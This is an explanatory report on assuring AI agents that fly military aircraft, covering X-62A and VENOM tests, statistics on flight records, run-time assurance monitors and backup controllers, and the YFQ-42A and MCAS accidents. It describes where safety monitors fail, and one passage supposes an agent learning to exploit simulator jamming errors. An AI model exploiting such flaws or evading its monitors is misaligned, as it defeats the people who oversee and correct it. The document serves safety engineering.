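The Aviationist (2026) describes tests of agents that evade missiles. Students at the Test Pilot School flew them through more than 100 test points, and Lockheed Martin said this demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer". Its engineers corrected the code during the campaign and loaded the new version onto the aircraft within hours. According to the article, it is unclear whether the team repeatedly retrained the agents between flights or followed a fixed plan. An agent that needed correcting after a flight had not transferred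 perfectly, and the test points may cover several versions.

### VENOM and combat beyond visual range

The X-62A is a single aircraft, but under the VENOM programme the Air Force and DARPA are converting a group of ordinary F-16s so that an agent can fly them. D'Urso (2026) writes in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* that the first one flew two years after the modifications began. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was controlling it in flight tests, with a pilot in the cockpit who could take over by flipping a switch.

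DARPA says the conversion automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. Much of the existing evidence about that software should therefore still apply. Engineers still have to show that the agent's commands stay within what the core software was designed to accept, because a network can move the controls in patterns that no pilot would. The announcement doesn't include the number of flights, any results or a comparison with simulation.

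According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, and the next step is combat beyond it. DARPA plans to use the VENOM jets for this in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, with several aircraft flying together. James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform and how far people can trust it.

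Collisions with the opponent are less likely at long range, but the simulator has to model more things accurately. A close-range fight depends mostly on how two aircraft move, which engineers can measure in flight. At long range, the agent acts on incomplete sensor data, possibly under jamming, and may wait minutes to learn whether a decision was good. Testers can record how their own radar behaves, but they know much less about an enemy's jammer. An agent might therefore learn to exploit an error in the simulated jamming that no peacetime flight would reveal.

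### Four uncrewed jets in a large exercise

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. Two designs, the General Atomics YFQ-42A and the Anduril YFQ-44A, are already in production. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that software from Shield AI enabled them to fly in formation and carry out tactics beyond visual range. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) describes a YFQ-42A firing a real missile at a virtual target over the Mojave Desert.

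In early December 2026, two jets of each type flew from Nevada to Florida for Exercise Emerald Flag. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* calls the exercise their largest evaluation to date. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, put the journey at about 1,785 miles and assume that crewed aircraft escorted the drones. The Air Force withheld further details of the trip.

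Lyndon Bartlett, operations director of the Air Force unit preparing these aircraft for service, said his unit wants to use the exercise to see whether the radio and the button for assigning a target work properly, and whether pilots come to trust the aircraft. These are useful things to learn, but pilots' trust would not by itself show that the aircraft is reliable, because they may trust it only because they have not yet seen it fail.

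### What a clean record can show

It is tempting to argue that an agent is safe because it has flown safely many times. The 3/n rule is too rough for small numbers of flights. After N clean ones, the exact 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/N).

The table assumes, generously, that none of the tests contained an unsafe act.

| Tests | Clean record assumed | Failure rate still possible |
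|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | 12 flights | 22 per cent of flights |
| DARPA's agents in the same month | 17 hours | about one failure every 6 hours |
| X-62A, whole ACE programme | 21 flights | 13 per cent of flights |
| X-62A, missile evasion | 100 test points | 3 per cent of test points |

The first three rows probably overlap, so their totals should not be added. The flights alone could not show that an agent was safe enough to fly without a safety pilot, although the true failure rates may be far lower than these limits and the testers also had evidence from simulation and ground tests.

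These limits are also too favourable, because the ACE team changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of software per flight. If the last version flew only once, its clean record is compatible with a failure rate of 95 per cent. The flights were not a random sample of future missions either, since the testers chose the conditions and gradually increased the difficulty. That is good practice in flight testing, but it means the record provides little evidence of how the software would handle a sudden emergency in bad weather.

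Even if the Air Force accepted a looser standard of one loss per 100,000 flight hours, testers would need about 300,000 hours without a loss to show that the aircraft met it. Trevithick and Altman report that the Air Force wants at least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2032. If each of 500 aircraft flew 200 hours a year, the fleet would need three years without a loss or a significant software change to reach that total, and a YFQ-42A has already crashed.

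### What the testers say the flights are for

The testers can fairly reply that they were not trying to prove the agents safe by counting flights. An official from the Air Force Research Laboratory's programme told Edwards Air Force Base that they fly the agents to "validate the difference from the simulator to live flights". Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told Kohler that dogfighting was a problem to solve so that the team could start testing autonomous AI in the air, and that the lessons apply to other tasks.

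A small number of flights is much better suited to measuring the simulator's errors. Suppose engineers use the simulator to predict the aircraft's path at each of 100 independent test points, compare the predictions with the actual flights and record the largest error. They can then be 95 per cent confident that at least 97 per cent of similar test points would have errors no larger. They could add errors of that size to the simulator, retrain the agent and see whether it still flew safely. Changing the agent between flights affects these results less, because the comparison tests the simulator's model of the aircraft, although a new agent may fly manoeuvres that the earlier comparisons did not cover.

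The reply would be stronger if the testers published those errors. The official accounts of the X-62A flights give the number of flights, the number of lines of code changed and the closest distance between aircraft, but not how far the X-62A departed from its predicted path. They show that the testers compared the simulator with real flight, but not how closely the two matched.

The flights also tested the safety process, meaning the gradual build-up, the limits and the pilots ready to take over. Although the agents changed, the 21 ACE flights can count together as a test of this process if it stayed the same. They are good evidence that a careful team can test unproven software in a fighter without an accident, but weaker evidence about the safety switch, because nobody had to use it in the dogfights. A Collaborative Combat Aircraft has no pilot on board, so its safety process has to rely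 on automatic limits and on people connected by radio.

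## Run-time assurance: monitors, backup controllers and safety filters

On the X-62A, safety pilots and an automatic trip system were ready to take control from agents that nobody had shown to be safe. Run-time assurance makes a similar arrangement a permanent part of the aircraft. A small, trusted monitor checks the aircraft's state many times a second. Near a safety limit, it restricts the main controller's commands or hands control to a backup controller. The argument for doing this has four premises:

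1. The monitor's limits rule out every kind of serious accident.
2. The monitor has accurate measurements and an accurate model of how the aircraft moves.
3. The monitor always acts while there is still time to stay within the limits.
4. The backup controller then keeps the aircraft within them.

If all four premises are true, the aircraft is safe whatever the main controller commands. That controller could be a neural network or a program full of bugs, and engineers could replace it without redoing the proof. The argument is valid, but the premises are hard to make true. In practice, the monitor must also raise few false alarms, or people will switch it off.

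### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

The idea of run-time assurance came from factories. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted a better production process because the last change to its control code had stopped the whole line. Running several copies of the software and following the majority did not solve this, because a new version had no effect when only a minority of the copies ran it, and a bug in it made the system fail when the majority did.

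Simplex, a design by Sha and colleagues, runs a new controller alongside a trusted one and judges the new one by its effect on the machine. They divided the machine's states into operational states, mishap states (in which damage or injury occurs) and hazardous states in between. If the new controller takes the machine out of its operational states, the trusted one takes over before a mishap. In one demonstration, audience members could put any bug into the software that balanced an upright pendulum. The researchers report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

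*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the simplex design to chip manufacturing. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace its later move into aviation in *ASTM F3269*. Sha discussed it in an aerospace context in 2001, and a study at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) used the name "run time assurance" in 2013. The standards organisation ASTM published F3269, its standard for uncrewed aircraft, in 2017 and revised it in 2021.

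The revised version, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), sets out four trusted parts: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, one or more backup controllers, and a switch. The designer draws two boundaries. The monitor selects a backup controller if the aircraft crosses the inner boundary, and run-time assurance has failed if the aircraft crosses the outer one. The space between them must be large enough to allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

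ASTM also requires designers to work out where the protection applies:

protected conditions = conditions the monitor covers ∩ conditions the backup covers,

where ∩ means "and also". If the survey aircraft's monitor works at speeds from 30 to 70 metres per second and its backup from 40 to 80, the aircraft has protection only from 40 to 70, and the operator must keep it in that range.

Nagarajan and colleagues add that the trusted parts need the same assurance level as the function they guard. If a failure of the agent could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and backup must all meet Level A. Meeting that level is still demanding, but these programs are much smaller than the agent.

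### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-known run-time assurance system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots. It came out of nearly three decades of research by Lockheed Martin, AFRL and NASA, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The US Air Force began using it on F-16s in autumn 2014. ASTM uses ground-collision avoidance as a worked example, treating the pilot as the "unassured function".

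The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the terrain or its buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control once the aircraft will clear the ground.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe how an automatic recovery system saved an F-16 and its student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The pilot lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. During the third call, the system took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

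AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, in a count from 2019 or later. It attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents. The saves are strong evidence that the monitor and its backup work in real emergencies, but the count leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

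Suppose a monitor caught 98 per cent of the situations in which an agent was about to destroy its aircraft. To meet the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the agent could create such a situation only once in 20 million hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take 60 million hours of testing without one such situation. That is a fiftieth of the 3 billion hours needed without a monitor, but still far too many to fly. So engineers need good evidence about the main controller even with a realistic monitor. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point, and ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor design.

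### Safe sets

An aircraft can be within all its limits and already be certain to break one later, so Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no limit now. The safe set is a subset of it containing only states from which a given controller can keep the aircraft within its limits from then on.

Take the drone that must stay at least 150 metres from a mast. The earlier example assumed that it could change speed instantly, but a real drone needs room to brake. If its distance is d, its closing speed v and its maximum braking a, the safe set is every state in which

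h = d − 150 − v² / 2a ≥ 0.

At 40 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 160 metres to stop. If it is 250 metres from the mast, it is still within the limit, but h is −60 because even at full braking it will come within 90 metres of the mast. The safe set also depends on the backup, since with brakes half as strong the drone would need 320 metres to stop.

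Engineers can rarely write such a formula for a whole aircraft, because too many quantities affect its motion. The monitor can instead test each command by simulating the backup in flight:

1. It predicts the aircraft's state one step ahead if the agent's command goes through.
2. From that state, it simulates the backup manoeuvre.
3. If the simulated path respects every limit and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as a circle in clear air, the command goes through.
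4. Otherwise the backup starts at once.

Starting the backup in step 4 is safe because the check on the previous command showed that the backup works from the present state. This method needs a good forecast, which becomes less reliable as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

### Switching, filtering and blending

A Simplex system switches completely from one controller to the other. This is simple to analyse, but the change can be abrupt. If the agent keeps steering towards the safety limit, control may also switch back and forth repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. Auto GCAS avoids chattering by continuing its recovery manoeuvre until the danger is over.

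A safety filter changes the command only as much as necessary. Many filters use a control barrier function, which extends the barrier certificate to a system whose command has not yet been chosen. In every state of the safe set, at least one available command must satisfy the certificate's condition, dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0. At each step, the filter picks the command closest to the one the agent proposed among those that satisfy this condition.

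The certificate for the simpler version of the drone limits its approach speed to 10 metres per second when it is 250 metres from the mast. If the agent commands 12, a switching system orders the drone to stop, while a filter lets it continue at 10. A third method, blending, takes a weighted average of the agent's command and the backup's command to stop. With equal weights, the drone would continue at 6.

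Filters that search for the closest safe command must calculate how the safety margin changes with every quantity in the model, which takes a lot of computing for an aircraft. Blending avoids this calculation.

### Guardrails on the X-62A

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested blending on the X-62A in September 2024 and published the results in March 2026. They believe it was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. Their system, Guardrails, calculates

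command = (1 − L) × pilot + L × backup, with L = exp(−b × max(0, h)).

Here h is the safety margin. It is roughly the smallest margin the aircraft would have at any point if the backup manoeuvre began now. L is the backup's share of control, and b sets how sharply the filter takes over. Suppose the margin is in seconds, b is 0.5, the pilot rolls towards a forbidden area at 40 degrees per second, and the backup would roll away at 20:

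| Margin h | Backup's share L | Resulting roll |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 2 per cent | 39 degrees per second towards the area |
| 2 seconds | 37 per cent | 18 degrees per second towards the area |
| 0.5 seconds | 78 per cent | 7 degrees per second away from it |
| 0 | 100 per cent | 20 degrees per second away from it |

With b at 1, the aircraft would still be rolling towards the area at 32 degrees per second with 2 seconds left, so the filter would take over later and more abruptly. With either value of b, the backup has full control when the margin reaches zero. Singletary and colleagues use this to prove that the modelled aircraft never leaves its safe set.

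The tests took in 14 test points over five flights, and the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits:

| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.2 and 4 g | pulled hard on the stick | the aircraft exceeded the limit by fractions of a g |
| Between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | tried to fly through the ceiling, then the floor | it stayed between them but oscillated mildly near the limits |
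| A geofence, a boundary the aircraft must not cross | flew straight at it, then tried for about 25 seconds to roll into it | it did not cross |
| Geofence, floor and g limits together | made several attempts in ten minutes | the geofence and floor held, with slight g overshoots |

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes. This is fair for the altitude limits and the geofence, but generous for the g limits, which they enforced by capping the command. In their model the aircraft never overshoots a command, but the real aircraft did. They suggest capping the command a little below the true limit or using a better model.

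The blending caused the oscillation. As the pilot pushed down towards the floor, the margin shrank and the backup's share of control grew until the aircraft climbed. The margin then recovered, and the pilot regained control and pushed down again. A sharper takeover would have reduced this, but Singletary and colleagues wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limit, a reason that mostly doesn't apply when an agent is flying.

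A human pilot, not an AI, gave the commands in all of these flights, although the article's introduction also mentions supervising AI-based controllers. The proof assumes that the desired command does not jump when the aircraft's state changes slightly. An agent that chooses between a hard left and a hard right turn could break this assumption. This may matter little in practice, since the backup has full control at zero margin, but these flights did not test it. Even if all 14 results count as clean, they are compatible with a failure rate of 19 per cent at similar test points.

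### The backup turn

Guardrails' backup is a 180-degree turn at constant height. The radius of a level turn is

R = V² / (g tan φ),

where V is the speed and φ the bank angle. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, R is about 2.35 kilometres. An aircraft flying straight at a geofence moves one full radius closer before it is flying parallel to it, so it must begin turning at least 2.35 kilometres away.

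Suppose the speed sensor reads 200 metres per second but the true speed is 220. Because the turn radius depends on the square of the speed, this 10 per cent difference increases the distance needed by 21 per cent, to 2.85 kilometres. If the designer added a margin of 300 metres, the aircraft begins its turn 2.65 kilometres from the geofence and crosses it by about 200 metres.

Other errors use up the margin too:

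| Error | Extra distance needed |
|---|---|
| True speed 220 metres per second instead of 200 | 490 metres |
| Bank of 58 degrees instead of 60 | 190 metres |
| Turn begins one second late | 200 metres |
| Wind of 20 metres per second towards the geofence | 380 metres |

Together they come to nearly 1.3 kilometres, more than half the radius of the turn. A system designed to allow for all of them will often turn the aircraft back when it is in no danger.

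The model in Guardrails leaves out wind and does not predict changes in speed. It also treats the aircraft as a point that always flies where its nose is pointing. Singletary and colleagues defend such simplifications by pointing to walking robots and drones that stayed safe with even cruder models. These examples reasonably support using a simple model, but they do not show how large the margin should be for a particular aircraft. Designers could get that number from the flight comparisons between simulator and aircraft.

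### When the measurements are wrong

A monitor with bad data can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed navigation unit that leads the ground-collision avoidance system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. To avoid this, the F-16's system does not start a recovery if it detects a fault in any equipment it depends on. This rule is sensible when a conscious pilot is on board. On an uncrewed aircraft, it would leave the agent flying without protection, perhaps using the same faulty data.

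ASTM's input manager has to reject impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and check whether different measurements agree. The false airspeed of 200 metres per second would pass the first check because it is an ordinary value. Satellite positions would show the aircraft moving at 220 metres per second over the ground, but a 20-metre-per-second tailwind would have the same effect. The monitor would need another airspeed sensor to distinguish a false reading from a tailwind.

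Since copies of a learned component tend to fail together, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends combining different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) address errors in the model by adding a second monitor, which estimates how uncertain the system's behaviour has become, and a backup controller designed to tolerate some physical failures. A monitor that checks only position and speed may act too late if the aircraft has lost part of its tail.

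### A backup that may have to fly for hours

A backup is easiest to trust when it is simple. The F-16 has one ground-avoidance manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots already knew from their training. It lasts only seconds, and then the pilot takes back control. If an agent's software has failed completely, its backup may have to fly the aircraft for the rest of the flight. A fixed-wing aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs out, so the backup must also be able to land it, which makes the backup a much larger program to verify.

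*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to use a backup controller without verifying it in advance. The backup keeps proposing complete escape paths, and a checker tests each one. The system stores each path that passes, so the aircraft can follow it if the next one fails. In a case study with simulated groups of F-16s, the neural networks flying them sometimes produced unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably avoided collisions. Safety then depends on the checker and its model of the aircraft. The stored path also becomes useless if something unexpected, such as another aircraft, enters it.

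### Limits missing from the list

The X-62A flights showed that the list of limits in Guardrails was incomplete. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and no limit prevented it. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. They also propose collision avoidance with other aircraft as future work. Until a designer adds that, a turn away from a geofence could put the aircraft in the path of another.

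The F-16's system is designed not to start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or at an excessive angle of attack. Its designers ranked its requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", and this order helped pilots accept the system. The pilot handles the situations it leaves out. If an AI agent were flying, engineers would have to cover each of these situations with another monitor or exclude it from the operating domain.

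When monitors issue conflicting commands, ASTM requires an arbitrator that selects exactly one source of commands at any moment. One NASA design deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, so an aircraft may cross a geofence while climbing away from a hill. The integrated system planned for the F-16 instead chooses a single manoeuvre that avoids both ground and air collisions. Hobbs and colleagues note that this gives better manoeuvres but costs much more and takes longer to develop. Other failures, such as surveying the wrong field, do not break any safety limit.

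### False alarms

A larger margin gives the monitor more time but also makes it intervene more often when nothing is wrong. To find a balance, the F-16's designers asked pilots in a 1995 study to fly at the ground and start a recovery when they became uncomfortable. Based on the results, they count a recovery as a nuisance if it begins more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would just scrape the ground.

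At 200 metres per second, an aircraft covers 300 metres in 1.5 seconds, so all the errors in terrain, position and timing have to fit within a small distance. Pilots can also choose a mode for low flying with smaller buffers, which gives less protection, or switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

Frequent false alarms might make an agent's supervisors lose patience with its monitor. Suppose an agent gets into real danger once in 100,000 hours and the monitor raises a false alarm once in 1,000 hours. About 99 of every 100 takeovers are then unnecessary, and each involves a sudden manoeuvre that nearby pilots do not expect. If one unnecessary takeover in 1,000 led to an accident, false alarms alone would cause one accident per million hours, a thousand times the limit for catastrophic failures.

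### Monitors for a taxiing network

Taxiing suits run-time assurance because the aircraft can usually stop. Singletary and colleagues list neural-network taxiing among the tasks where the approach has succeeded. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the 2017 version of ASTM's standard to learned components in general.

Suppose a network steers an aircraft from camera images and must keep it within 8 metres of the centre line. The aircraft taxis at 10 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If the network steers 10 degrees off course and the monitor takes one second to react, the aircraft rolls 35 metres before it stops and drifts about 6 metres sideways. The monitor must therefore order a stop before the aircraft is more than about 2 metres from the line.

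The monitor also needs its own measurement of position. If it relied on the network's estimate of the distance to the centre line, one bad estimate would affect both. If the monitor's measurement could be off by 1.5 metres, it would have to act at a measured distance of about 40 centimetres and would repeatedly stop the aircraft unnecessarily. At half the speed, the aircraft drifts only about 2 metres, so the monitor can wait until the measured distance is 4.5 metres, even with the position error.

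Stopping is safe on an empty taxiway but dangerous on a runway where another aircraft is about to land. The monitor therefore needs data on where the aircraft is on the airport and, for some locations, a different backup, such as leaving the runway before stopping.

### Verifying the monitor's own code

The monitor is also a program, so it can have bugs. Engineers at NASA write some monitors in a language called Copilot. They state a condition, such as a drone being about to switch to autopilot without a satellite navigation signal, and Copilot translates it into a program in C, a language commonly used for flight software. When the condition occurs, the C program calls a function that responds to it.

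In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) describe CopilotVerifier, a tool they built to check each translation. It proves that the engineer's description and the C program start in matching states, and that if they match before a step, they make the same calls during the step and still match after it. The two therefore behave alike for any sequence of inputs.

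The tool found several bugs in Copilot. In one, the C version of a function returned 1 for an input of zero when it should have returned 0. A monitor that applied this function to an aircraft's climb rate would have counted level flight as a climb. Developers have since corrected the bugs. Scott and colleagues also used the tool to verify monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. The tool took less than a second to finish the main step of the proof for a monitor that warns when two aircraft get too close.

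The proof still depends on other software. CopilotVerifier analyses the C program with compiler optimisations switched off, but the version that flies may have them switched on. For floating-point calculations, it normally checks only that the monitor's specification and the C program perform the same operations in the same order. It also assumes that the function responding to an alarm does not overwrite the monitor's memory. It does not check whether the engineer chose the right condition to monitor or whether that function starts the right backup. For the Langley drones, tests and measurements provided the evidence that the monitors used limited time and memory.

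## Which failures monitors and human supervisors catch, and which they miss

A monitor can help only if someone has chosen the right limit and the right signal reaches it in time. Designers rely on human supervisors to catch most of the failures that monitors miss. Accidents and hazard analyses show that monitors and supervisors can both miss a failure, and that a single fault can disable more than one layer of protection.

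### Nine failures and the layers meant to catch them

The times in this table are rough estimates for the survey aircraft flying at 50 metres per second, except where the table lists another aircraft.

| Failure | Layer meant to catch it | Signal it needs | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the flight envelope (the speeds, angles and loads the aircraft can stand) | envelope monitor | airspeed, angle of attack, load | under a second after a violent command, several seconds in a gradual loss of speed |
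| Collision with the ground or another aircraft | ground-collision or traffic avoidance | position and terrain map, or the other aircraft's track | 50 seconds for oncoming traffic at 5 kilometres; a window of about 1.5 seconds for an F-16 near the ground |
| Crossing a geofence | geofence monitor with a backup turn | position, speed, wind, correct boundary | the turn must begin at least 14 seconds before the boundary |
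| Perception error | comparison with a different kind of sensor | an independent measurement of the same thing | about a second when steering on a taxiway, minutes when surveying the wrong field |
| Conditions outside the operating domain | pre-flight check, on-board domain monitor, supervisor | weather, visibility, traffic, signs that sensor data look unfamiliar | minutes for an approaching storm, seconds for sudden glare |
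| Pursuing the wrong goal | supervisor | the agent's plan, and knowledge of what the order meant | until the first action that nobody can undo |
| Lost link | on-board lost-link procedure | time since the last valid message | seconds if traffic is near, otherwise until the fuel runs out |
| Bad configuration data | check by a person or a separate program | an independent measurement, for example of weight | plenty before take-off, perhaps seconds after it |
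| Fault shared by controller and monitor | a layer with its own sensors, software and power | a signal the fault does not affect | whatever the original failure allows, less the time it takes to notice |

Automatic monitors are best at catching the first three failures, because engineers can express each limit as a number and the aircraft can measure how close it is to that limit. They are worst at catching a wrong goal, such as surveying the wrong field, because only someone who knows what the order meant can see the mistake.

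Bad configuration data can make a correctly working monitor ineffective. For example, if an operator enters the wrong coordinates for a geofence, the monitor will keep the aircraft inside the wrong boundary.

### The YFQ-42A crash of 6 April 2026

At about 1 pm on 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued the same day, reports that nobody was hurt and that the company had paused flight tests. *General Atomics’ YFQ-42A CCA resumes flying testing* (Molinelli, 2026) calls the crash the first known flight accident among the Air Force's first group of Collaborative Combat Aircraft prototypes.

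General Atomics and the Air Force reviewed the accident together. According to the company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), it happened because the autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The aircraft was a total loss. Engineers changed the software, technical authorities endorsed the changes, and flights resumed on 20 May, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*.

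The fault was in the flight autonomy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) notes that Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing the mission autonomy separately. The accident is therefore not evidence that an AI pilot made a bad decision. It shows that an agent depends on the software below it, which can also be new and little tested.

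In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), General Atomics' president, David Alexander, said the company's standard autopilot had flown nearly 700,000 sorties, but on long-endurance drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A's new autopilot, designed for fighter manoeuvres, had made only about 43 flights. Even 43 flights without a failure would not have ruled out a crash rate of one in 15 flights.

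Trimble describes the new autopilot as a non-linear inversion design. An autopilot of this kind contains a mathematical model of the aircraft, and works backwards from the motion it should produce to the control deflection needed. For pitch, a simplified version is

deflection = (I × desired pitch acceleration − M) / K,

where I is the aircraft's resistance to rotation, M is the turning force, or moment, that the model predicts with the controls centred, and K is the moment added by each degree of deflection. M depends on the centre of gravity. If the wings produce 40,000 newtons of lift and the model has the centre of gravity 10 centimetres out of place, M is wrong by 4,000 newton-metres. The nose then moves in a way the autopilot did not intend, until feedback from the motion sensors corrects it.

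Errors in weight matter most at low speed. An aircraft 10 per cent heavier than its autopilot assumes needs about 5 per cent more speed to produce enough lift. These examples illustrate how such errors work and are not a reconstruction of the accident.

The company and the Air Force have not said how large the error was, or whether the autopilot used bad data or mishandled good data. They also have not said how the error led to the crash, whether the mission autonomy was running, whether a monitor tripped, or whether a supervisor tried to intervene.

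We can therefore only infer which monitor would have helped. A geofence or traffic monitor would probably have made no difference. A monitor around the mission autonomy might not have helped either, because the same autopilot would have had to fly its backup manoeuvre. The YFQ-42A has envelope protections, but Trimble reports that engineers must program them into that autopilot, so an error in weight might also have affected the limits.

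A separate check before or during the take-off run seems more promising. Sensors in the landing gear could measure the load on each wheel, which gives the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Its acceleration at a known thrust would give a second estimate of the weight. It is unclear whether either check would have caught this error, because the relevant details are not public.

On the day of the crash, a company spokesman said that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended". This is a reasonable description of how they protected people, since nobody was hurt, but it is less convincing for the aircraft.

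Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter programmes, told Defense One that the response supported a policy of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. That policy makes sense for an uncrewed jet over a desert, but it works best for faults that appear within a few dozen flights. Both makers won production contracts in June, according to Novelly (2026) in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*.

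### How one sensor turned MCAS into a hazard

On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function meant to improve handling became a hazard when a sensor failed. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. MCAS was fixed automation, not an agent, but it worked much like many monitors, changing the controls when a measurement passed a limit.

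NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains that MCAS could act when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to start it. If the pilots countered it with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, it pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Three crews faced this fault:

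| Flight | Difference between the two sensors | Crew's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | about 20 degrees | countered several nose-down inputs, then switched off the electric trim | landed |
| Lion Air, 29 October 2018 | about 20 degrees | countered more than 20 inputs, the last few only partly | all 189 people on board died |
| Ethiopian Airlines, 10 March 2019 | about 59 degrees | apparently switched off the electric trim, then switched it on again | all 157 people on board died |

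The two Lion Air flights used the same aircraft on consecutive days. Indonesian investigators found that a replacement sensor had not been calibrated properly (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019). A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit on the first flight and seems to have been crucial to the recovery, the Anchorage Daily News (2019) reports. It adds that Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about MCAS.

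Boeing had counted on the pilots as a layer of protection. It assumed, based on FAA guidance, that they would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Partly because of such assumptions, Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" instead of "catastrophic". The FAA allows a major failure to happen about 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one.

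Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail, but it did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement. In the real emergencies, the faulty reading that triggered the tail movement also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. These warnings distracted the pilots who had to stop the movement. The NTSB responded with seven recommendations to the FAA, including better ways to test assumptions about how pilots react when several alerts sound together.

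An indicator light showing that MCAS was active might have helped the crews understand what was happening, but according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing rejected the idea.

### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop if the software must wait for their approval before it acts. A human is on the loop if the software acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. Both can apply to the same aircraft, such as a combat drone that waits for approval to fire a missile but chooses its own turns.

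Whether a human is in the loop or on the loop matters most when that person does not respond. A system with a human in the loop then takes no action, which is safe if the action was firing a missile but dangerous if it was a turn to avoid a collision. A system with a human on the loop acts anyway, so the supervisor has to notice any mistake in time to stop it.

Designers are moving people from flying the aircraft to supervising it. *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) quotes an Anduril executive as saying that no operator with "a stick and throttle" was flying the YFQ-44A behind the scenes.

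A dogfight leaves a supervisor very little time. Two jets closing at 1,200 miles per hour cover a mile in three seconds, the response time Boeing had assumed. At one mile, a collision course differs by only about 5 degrees from one that misses by 500 feet. If the radio link adds a second of delay, the supervisor must see the danger when the jets are about 1.3 miles apart. An on-board safety pilot, as on the X-62A, avoids the link delay but still must recognise the danger. People can set limits beforehand and stop a fight that is going badly, but they cannot be relied on to prevent a sudden collision.

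### One supervisor and several aircraft

Suppose each aircraft needs 20 seconds of a supervisor's attention every three minutes. One person could supervise nine aircraft (180 / 20 = 9) only if no two ever needed help at the same time. If requests come at random, the supervisor will already be busy with another aircraft for about one in three requests when there are four aircraft, and about two in three when there are eight.

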